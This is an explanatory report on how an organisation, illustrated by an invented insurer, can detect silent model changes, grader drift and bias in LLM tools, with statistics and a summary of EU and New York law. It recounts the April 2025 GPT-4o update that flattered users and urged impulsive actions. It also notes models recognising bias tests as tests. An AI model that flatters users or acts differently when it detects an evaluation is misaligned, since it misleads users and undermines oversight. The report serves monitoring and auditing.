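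The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer, so using a public model through a provider does not guarantee that it stays the same. Nobody confirmed the changes. Of the companies they contacted, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities that the checks require.

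In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They looked for short inputs to which the model's two likeliest first words are almost tied, because even a tiny change in the model can then change which word it produces. To find them, they sent many candidates three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced different answers. They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the endpoints they checked were cheap, so the rate of change may not apply to the services that large companies buy.

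Both methods show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the answers are worse. The insurer could use one of them and run its test claims whenever it detects a change.

Requesting a dated model version reduces the risk that its behaviour will change but doesn't remove it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, 5,400 times each year. The model decided how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. Taken together, nine measured effects of name and university differed between the two years by more than chance would plausibly explain (p = 0.005). No single effect differed significantly after correction for testing nine. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable difference from the September 2026 results, so ordinary variation between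 runs is a less likely explanation for the change between years.

The evidence has a gap because the 2025 records include the code that requested the version but not the version that answered. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints during 2025. The two results are compatible if the change came later, or if it affected long tasks but not the first word of a reply to "x".

Facchini's results also show how easily comparing two dates can mislead. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage of founders from elite universities halved within five weeks. But it had changed about as much between the first and second halves of a single run in September, so Facchini treats this as instability, not drift. An insurer that tested once before an update and once after it could mistake such instability for drift.

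*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change in a Claude model whose name Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. The model reasoned at length before answering in 59% of repeats in June and in 100% in a later run. One part of the bias the study measured halved, while a related part stayed the same. A single overall score can therefore hide drift, so the insurer should keep separate results for each type of test claim.

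Contracts can hinder such tests. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use broadly enough to discourage outside evaluation. An insurer testing its own claims tool is hardly a competitor, but it would be wise to get written permission to test when it signs the contract.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Even a provider's own fixed tests can miss a fault if none of them measures the behaviour that goes wrong. OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, tests on fixed datasets generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company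 had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It chose to launch because of the positive results from users.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began to restore the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

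A bigger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so the trial judged the update partly by the same kind of signal that may have caused the fault. An insurer would have a similar problem if it judged its claims tool by how rarely handlers edit a draft, because a model that wrote more persuasive refusals would score better whether or not the refusals were right.

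OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release if testers have doubts, even when the metrics are good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. Customers who rely on a provider's notices will therefore miss changes that the provider underestimates.

### Human checks and late answers

If the correct answers themselves change, as with the e-scooter ruling, people have to judge new cases. The insurer should choose these cases at random, because appeals come only from customers who object and handlers override only the mistakes they notice. Whoever checks a claim should decide it from the file before seeing the draft, since a well-written refusal can be convincing.

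If staff check 300 random drafts and find three errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could easily be 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need to check about 800 drafts. At 300 a week, that takes just under three weeks. If each check takes 15 minutes, the work would occupy two full-time employees.

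Late answers also make recent weeks look better than they are, because some of their errors have not yet come to light. Suppose a normal week's drafts eventually lead to ten successful appeals, five of them within 40 days, and the update doubles both numbers. After 40 days, a faulty week has ten successful appeals. A manager who compares that with a normal week's final total, also ten, will see nothing wrong. Comparing it with the five that normal weeks had reached after 40 days shows that successful appeals have doubled.

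Organisations can also use an early result in place of the final one. Dolin and colleagues mention hospitals that use readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for outcomes at 90 days, but warn that such substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time. The insurer could count overrides, which it knows the same day. But if handlers get busier and approve more drafts unread, overrides will fall even if the model gets worse, and only the random checks would reveal the decline.

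### Correcting an automated grader

Suppose an automated grader reads all 2,000 drafts a week and flags 80% of the wrong ones (its sensitivity) and 5% of the correct ones (its false-positive rate). If *p* is the true error rate, then

flagged share = 0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, the grader flags 0.8% + 4.95% = 5.75% of drafts. If *p* doubles to 2%, it flags 1.6% + 4.9% = 6.5%. Weekly flags rise only from 115 to 130, because about 99 of the original 115 were false. The weekly count normally varies by about ten, so an alarm that goes off in 1% of normal weeks would detect the doubling in about 20% of weeks.

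Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

true error rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the faulty week, this is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula for the share of correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate the grader's two rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people and the grader have both judged. Their confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

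This uncertainty is a serious problem when errors are rare. To estimate the insurer's error rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 13,000 correct drafts just to measure the grader's false-positive rate precisely enough. Checking about 1,500 random drafts would give the same precision without a grader. The correction is more useful where errors are common.

The insurer would do better to have people read the flagged drafts. They would confirm about 16 errors in a normal week and 32 after the update. An alarm at 27 would go off in fewer than 1% of normal weeks and catch the doubling in about 83% of faulty ones. People would also need to read a random sample of unflagged drafts, in case the grader is missing more than the company thinks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in live use that detected only about a fifth of known failure patterns and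 flagged nothing in one part of the study. The paper notes that a flagged share near zero from such a grader gives no information about the true error rate.

The correction also fails when somebody updates the grader but keeps using its old rates. Suppose the update raises false positives from 5% to 6% while the drafting model's error rate stays at 1%. The grader now flags 6.74% of drafts, and the formula with the old rates gives an error rate of 2.3%. Underestimating the error rate is worse. If false positives fall to 4% just as the true error rate doubles to 2%, the formula gives 0.7%, and the company will believe its model has improved.

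Such changes may come without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as a grader. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. Two batches of runs are too few to rule out other explanations, but the result is a good reason to distrust a grader that nobody has rechecked.

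*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether the grader or the system it scores has changed. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of "anchor" outputs, and the grader rescores them at regular intervals. Changes to the system cannot affect these existing outputs, so if their scores move, the grader has changed.

Anchors don't reveal every problem with a grader. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can lose its agreement with people because the cases change. A grader that was reliable on burst pipes may be poor at storm damage, yet still score old anchors about burst pipes correctly. Fresh human labels solve this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company's system in which people review about 300 outputs a week, with extra weight on new items, and the company revises the grader's instructions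 when agreement drops.

The grader's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. This difference is 0.75 for the insurer's grader and would be zero for one that guessed. On biology questions, it was 0.38 when one grader in the study judged one model's answers and 0.09 when the same grader judged another's. In one comparison, a correction that assumed equal error rates gave high confidence that the worse model was better. The insurer should therefore recalibrate its grader after every update to the drafting model, even if the grader hasn't changed.

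### Control charts and repeated looks

Whatever the company counts, it has to decide when a rise is large enough to act on. The alarm at 32 errors a week, from the earlier example of pooled counts, is a simple control chart: a weekly figure with a fixed limit. It works well for sudden jumps but slowly for small, lasting increases, because it ignores all previous weeks. A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds them up:

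new sum = old sum + this week's errors − *k*, or zero if that is negative

The value *k* lies between the normal level and the level the insurer wants to detect. If the normal level is 20 errors a week and the insurer wants to catch a rise to 26, it sets *k* at 23 and the alarm at a sum of 13.

| Week | Errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 7 |
| 4 | 27 | 11 |
| 5 | 26 | 14, alarm |

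No weekly count comes near 32, but the chart raises an alarm in the fifth week. On average, the chart takes about five weeks to detect a lasting rise to 26, compared with seven for the fixed limit. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every three years. A company can run both methods, which is useful because the fixed limit is faster if errors double to 40. It then has a 91% chance of raising an alarm in the first week, compared with 76% for the chart.

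The same chart works for confirmed flags or failed test prompts. Dolin and colleagues cite researchers who used it to track changes in medical AI inputs, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests it for tracking a grader's scores on a fixed set of anchors.

Ordinary significance tests are less suitable because their error rates apply to a single test. If the insurer tests each week's data with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually give a false alarm if repeated indefinitely. A stricter limit delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it.

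Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data. Suppose an insurer has people check 300 random drafts a week and expects three errors normally, or six if the error rate has doubled. It starts with a score of 1. Each week, it multiplies the score by the probability of that week's result if the rate has doubled, divided by the probability if nothing has changed. For *x* errors, the Poisson formula gives a multiplier of e^(−3) × 2^x, so three errors multiply the score by about 0.4 and six by about 3.2. If staff find five, seven and six errors in three successive weeks, the score rises from 1 to about 1.6, then 10, then 32.

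The insurer raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the error rate has not changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the insurer checks it.

The drawback is slower detection in some cases. After a year of normal weeks the score is close to zero, and it takes a long time to rise again when a new fault appears. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its sum fall below zero, but it can then guarantee only that false alarms will be rare, not that there will probably never be one. Farran's own sequential monitor also estimates when a change began. On a standard benchmark it detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when only part of the data had drifted.

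A company with 20 teams and several measures for each runs many tests at once, which produces still more false alarms. Dolin and colleagues point to procedures that control the share of false alarms among all alarms raised.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about normal weeks. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied sequential detectors to real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every limit tried, because the data did not behave as the theory required. At the insurer, one storm could have the same result by affecting several weeks of claims. The paper recommends counting how often a monitor goes off on clean data before relying on it, and reports that most of the damage came from the automatic response to alarms. For the insurer, that means first replaying a year of old records through each monitor, and responding to an alarm with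 a minor step, such as running the test claims again, before anyone switches the tool off.

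## How can bias be found when no single case shows it?

An alarm on total errors can miss a fault that makes the insurer's model worse for one group of customers and slightly better for everyone else. Reading individual cases often doesn't help either. Suppose the model also chooses which claims to fast-track, which means the insurer pays them at once without an inspection. It sends one customer's claim for a stolen bicycle to the ordinary queue because the receipt is hard to read. A handler who checked the file would probably find that reason sensible, but she wouldn't know that the model had fast-tracked other customers with equally bad receipts.

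*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models on pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, made the same decision on both applications in about 94% of 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it would have called back only the candidate with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. Someone who saw only one of these pairs could have taken it as evidence of bias in either direction, depending on the pair. If chance had decided these 1,396 pairs, about 698 would have gone each way. The totals show that the model favoured white names, with a callback rate 2.12 percentage points higher than for Black names.

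### Comparing outcomes and errors

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio, which divides one group's rate of good outcomes by the rate of the group that does best. If the model fast-tracks 20% of one group's claims and 16% of another's, the ratio is 16/20 = 0.8, which is exactly the four-fifths threshold in US guidance. The insurer can calculate the ratio on the day the decisions are made, because it doesn't need to know which decisions were correct.

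For the same reason, the ratio cannot show whether the decisions were right. In the following example, 300 of every 1,000 claims in each group meet the company's conditions for fast-tracking.

| Per 1,000 claims | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify, fast-tracked | 190 | 150 |
| Qualify, not fast-tracked | 110 | 150 |
| Do not qualify, fast-tracked | 10 | 50 |
| Do not qualify, not fast-tracked | 690 | 650 |
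| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 110/300 = 37% | 150/300 = 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10/700 = 1.4% | 50/700 = 7.1% |

The ratio is a perfect 1, yet the model is much worse at judging claims from the smaller group. The false-negative rate is the share of qualifying claims that the model holds back, which measures the harm to deserving customers. The false-positive rate is the share of non-qualifying claims that it lets through. Here, false positives cost the company money, but in a system that flags suspected fraud, they would harm honest customers.

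Equal error rates do not guarantee equal outcomes. Suppose 30% of the larger group's claims and 20% of the smaller group's qualify for fast-tracking. A model with a false-negative rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 3% for both groups will fast-track 20.1% of the larger group's claims and 14.4% of the smaller group's, a ratio of 0.72. The company should next ask why the smaller group's claims qualify less often, because its conditions for fast-tracking may be unfair.

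The ratio is also a poor measure of bias when nearly everyone gets the good outcome. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims from native speakers and 3% from people who write in a second language. The ratio of correct payments is 97/99, or 0.98, which is close to equal even though the second group's valid claims are wrongly refused three times as often.

The disadvantage of error rates is that someone has to establish the correct decision on each claim. To have a good chance of detecting that gap between 1% and 3%, staff would need to check about 765 valid claims from each group, which would take about 380 hours in total at 15 minutes per claim. If the checkers share the model's bias, the comparison will make the model look fair when it isn't.

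### How many claims the insurer needs

Suppose one claim in five comes from the smaller group, and the true fast-track rates are 20% and 16%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With *p₁* and *p₂* for the two rates, the number of claims it needs from the smaller group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/4 + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

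The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first term in the square brackets is divided by four because the larger group makes four times as many claims. This gives

n = 7.84 × [0.16/4 + 0.1344] / 0.04² = 7.84 × 0.1744 / 0.0016 ≈ 855

One team handles 100 claims a week, of which 20 come from the smaller group, so it would need 855/20 ≈ 43 weeks. By then the provider may well have replaced the model. The 20 teams together see 400 such claims a week and need just over two weeks. (A common variant of the formula gives about 920 claims, which makes little difference.)

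A team that calculated its ratio every week would mostly be measuring chance. Even if the model treated both groups alike, the ratio would fall below four-fifths in about a third of weeks. Pooling solves most of this problem, but the four-fifths threshold is still a poor way to detect bias. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured ratio will be above the threshold about half the time, however many claims the company collects. Testing whether the two rates differ and reporting the likely range of the gap is better.

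### Combined groups and repeated tests

Bias can also affect people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Suppose the fast-track rates are as follows, with equal numbers of men and women in both groups.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Smaller group | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Women in the smaller group do much worse than the men in it, but checking by sex and by group separately doesn't show this. Only one claim in ten comes from these women, so even the 20 teams together need about four weeks to collect 855 such claims.

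Adding age and disability produces dozens of combinations, and false alarms add up as they do with weekly tests. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the twenty is then tested at the 0.25% level, which raises the number of claims needed from 855 to about 1,630. One team would need 81 weeks to collect that many, and the whole company about four. The insurer should therefore choose in advance a few combinations it has reason to worry about, and treat anything it finds elsewhere as a lead to check on new claims.

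### Differences in case mix

Groups may also make different kinds of claims. Suppose the model fast-tracks 30% of simple claims and 5% of complex ones, whoever makes them. Suppose also that 60% of the larger group's claims are simple, but only 44% of the smaller group's are.

Larger group: 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 5% = 20%

Smaller group: 0.44 × 30% + 0.56 × 5% = 16%

The same gap disappears when the insurer compares simple claims with simple claims and complex claims with complex ones. An overall figure can also hide a gap. For the pymetrics hiring algorithms, the overall ratio was acceptable, but the ratios for some positions were below four-fifths.

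Such adjustments can also hide real bias. If the model labels claims as simple or complex, and tends to label a claim complex when the letter contains grammatical mistakes, comparing claims with the same label hides the unfair labelling. The insurer should adjust only for features that it could defend to a customer and that the model did not influence.

### What paired tests have found in hiring

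Paired tests like those of Gao and colleagues avoid the problem of case mix, because the two applications differ only in the name. They also need no personal data about real applicants. Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names or men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. Most later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or gender. An employer that looked only for disadvantage to minorities would have missed most of these gaps, and one that tested its tool only once might have missed a reversal when the provider changed the model.

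Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and medical emergencies. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after correction for multiple testing. For hiring, this is fairly strong evidence that any average penalty is very small, since the data rule out one larger than 0.052 places when a model ranks four candidates. The tests could have missed penalties of up to 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 places in medicine. They also signalled race and gender only through names and used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

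List order mattered at least as much as race or gender. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, so an employer that lists applicants alphabetically may be giving those with names early in the alphabet a small, arbitrary advantage.

When four candidates differed only in their names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the candidates' quality and balanced names and quality across many requests. The models then mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time. The insurer should build its own tests the same way.

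Differences in case mix also nearly misled these researchers. In a check on the wording of the instructions, scores for Black names seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to those for white names because the two sets of names had been attached to different applications. On the applications that both sets shared, the difference was 0.01 points.

The wording of a job advert may matter more. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models, including Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Adverts that stressed assertive qualities lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts with coded hints about who was unwelcome lowered those of non-white candidates by a large margin. This seems to contradict the other two studies, possibly because several of the models are older and all were given an explicit label for the candidate's group, which the study identifies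 as the main cause of the bias. An employer can't assume from any of these results that its own tool, with its own instructions and adverts, is fair.

### Finding bias in complaints

Tests and comparisons cover only the groups somebody thought to examine, whereas complaints can come from anyone. The difficulty is that people differ in how readily they complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users. The result depends on two things:

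share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative readiness is its number of reports per case of harm, divided by the average. Suppose the smaller group makes 20% of the insurer's claims but 35% of its complaints, a ratio of 1.75. If the insurer assumes that this group files at most 25% more complaints per case of harm than average, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers harm at least 40% more often than the average customer.

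The whole argument depends on that assumption, which complaint data alone cannot confirm. The argument also can only detect extra harm, not rule it out. If a group suffers twice the average harm but complains half as readily, the ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the extra harm doesn't show. This may well be true of people who write in a second language, so the insurer should not treat a lack of complaints from them as evidence that they are treated fairly.

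The insurer can check after every report because the method uses sequential tests, like the one for weekly checks of drafts. In a simplified version, each complaint from the smaller group multiplies the score by 1.375, and every other complaint multiplies it by 0.875. These multipliers average 1 if the group makes 25% of complaints, the highest share that the assumption about readiness can explain. If the share is 35%, the score takes roughly 120 complaints to reach the alarm level of 20. That would take about 12 weeks across the company, with ten successful appeals a week, but more than four years for a single team with one every two weeks. To watch several groups, the insurer applies the Bonferroni correction again, multiplying the alarm level by the number of groups.

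Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group with more than twice its expected share of reports. One version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, before studies confirmed the pattern. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

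The second trial used real decisions on US mortgages but simulated the complaints. It defined harm as the refusal of a loan to someone with a healthy ratio of debt to income, and compared 115 groups. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the same test needed 638 complaints on average to flag a group that made up at least 1.2 times its expected share of complaints. The first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.70 on average. With a threshold of 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 complaints. In one setting where people with weak finances complained most, a faster version flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal. The method is therefore better for deciding where to investigate than for proving discrimination.

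Collecting complaints is not enough. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many reporting systems do not deliberately try to combine reports, and those systems appear to have had little effect beyond the individual cases.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Except for the paired tests, these methods require data on each customer's group. The insurer knows most customers' ages and perhaps their sex, but rarely their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. It can ask, but some people will refuse, and they may differ from those who answer.

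An organisation can also guess people's sex or ethnicity from a proxy. First names indicate sex fairly well, though not for everyone. For ethnicity, US researchers and regulators have combined surnames with the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood. This fails for people who took a spouse's surname, have a name common in several groups, or live in a mixed area. Disability has no comparable proxy, because neither a name nor an address reveals it.

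Even a good proxy for group membership shrinks the measured gap between groups, because it puts some claims in the wrong group. Suppose 20 of 100 claims come from the smaller group, and the proxy correctly labels 80% of those but also assigns 5% of the larger group's claims to the smaller group. Of the 20 claims it labels as the smaller group's, only 16 are correct.

Labelled smaller: (16 × 16% + 4 × 20%) / 20 = 16.8%

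Labelled larger: (76 × 20% + 4 × 16%) / 80 = 19.8%

The measured gap falls from four points to three, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. The insurer needs about 1,565 claims with the smaller group's label instead of 855. The calculation assumes that the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to how the model treats people. If the proxy recognises mainly the most distinctive names, and the model reacts to the same names, the measured gap may be too large.

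When the data are merely incomplete, the company can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose it knows of 1,000 claims from the smaller group, 160 of them fast-tracked, and has another 250 claims from people of unknown ethnicity. If all 250 belonged to the smaller group, its true fast-track rate could range from 160/1,250 = 12.8%, if none of the 250 were fast-tracked, to 410/1,250 = 32.8%, if all were. Such an extreme is unlikely, but the range shows how much the missing answers could affect the rate.

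### What EU law now allows

In Europe, the insurer needs legal permission to use some of this information. EU data protection law lets organisations process special categories of data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not special categories. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The stated reasons are that a deployer's actions can also cause bias and that systems outside the high-risk class can also discriminate.

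The new rule, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
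- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition is a good reason to try paired tests before collecting anything. The fifth is also a reason to keep ethnicity in a separate file, since a company may need the claim's ordinary log for much longer. The ban on access by others still allows the insurer's 20 teams to pool their data, but it stops several insurers from putting customers' ethnicity into a shared database. They could probably still exchange totals that identify nobody.

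Before the law passed, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to National Law Review. Article 4a follows that advice, but it only permits the processing and does not itself require anyone to look for bias.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have automated tools audited for bias if the tools substantially help to decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial products. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate selection-rate ratios by sex, by ethnicity and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

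The law does not require data on false positives or false negatives. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors may not infer a person's sex or ethnicity, but they may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data and may pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different jobs. The law also does not require any particular action if the results are bad, though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

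For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of them use software to track applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

Of the audits the researchers found, 53% contained at least one ratio below four-fifths, which is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. But 83% of audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Where the number of these applicants was known, 70% of ratios could be below four-fifths in the best-and-worst-case calculation. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

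Pooling data across employers made the audits harder to interpret. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, probably from the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. Some auditors used test data instead, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives no information about a real tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old results.

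The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

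The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more technical help with reviews. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Enforcement will therefore still depend largely on rejected applicants, who each see only one decision and can't compare it with the others.

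## What does the law require organisations to log, monitor and report?

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest general duties to log, monitor and report AI failures, but most of them do not apply yet. In the United States, several states require reports from the developers of the most powerful models, and federal regulators collect reports on cars and medical devices. New York City's law covers little besides bias in hiring tools.

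### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the relevant duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants, or safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not handling motor, home or travel claims, so the invented insurer's claims tool is probably not high-risk. If the insurer also sold health insurance and bought a tool from a software firm to set the premiums, that tool would be high-risk, with the software firm as its provider and the insurer as its deployer.

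| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, pass on problems |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
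| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on security cameras. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The premium tool could therefore comply while logging much less than the windscreen investigation needed, unless the technical standards now in preparation require more.

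The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the six-month minimum for deployers, and *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) notes that Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months would have been enough for the windscreen customer, who appealed after 38 days. But neither duty covers logs that someone else controls, and the software firm's model supplier may delete its own much sooner. Under the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the software firm and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. That agreement would be a good place to set how long the supplier keeps its logs.

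As the deployer, the insurer must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If the insurer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it must take over the provider's reporting duty.

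Financial institutions, which normally include insurers, are a large exception. They satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules were not written to address wrong model outputs, and an insurer could follow them without measuring an error rate.

Article 26 does not require a deployer to combine its teams' records. Article 72 is the closest the Act comes to pooled monitoring. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, including data from deployers. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A provider with 50 insurers as customers could therefore detect a fault that produces only one or two errors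 at each. How well this works depends on what the insurers send, since the article provides only that deployers "may" supply the data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

### Reports of serious incidents

A serious incident under the Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for disruption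 of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful practice that harms people collectively in several EU countries. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

These deadlines start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of a problem, so they limit how long reporting can take but not how long detection can take. A company that monitors badly may never become aware of a problem it would have had to report. The monitoring duties should prevent this, but neither Article 26 nor Article 72 specifies how quickly monitoring must detect an error or how small an error it must be able to detect.

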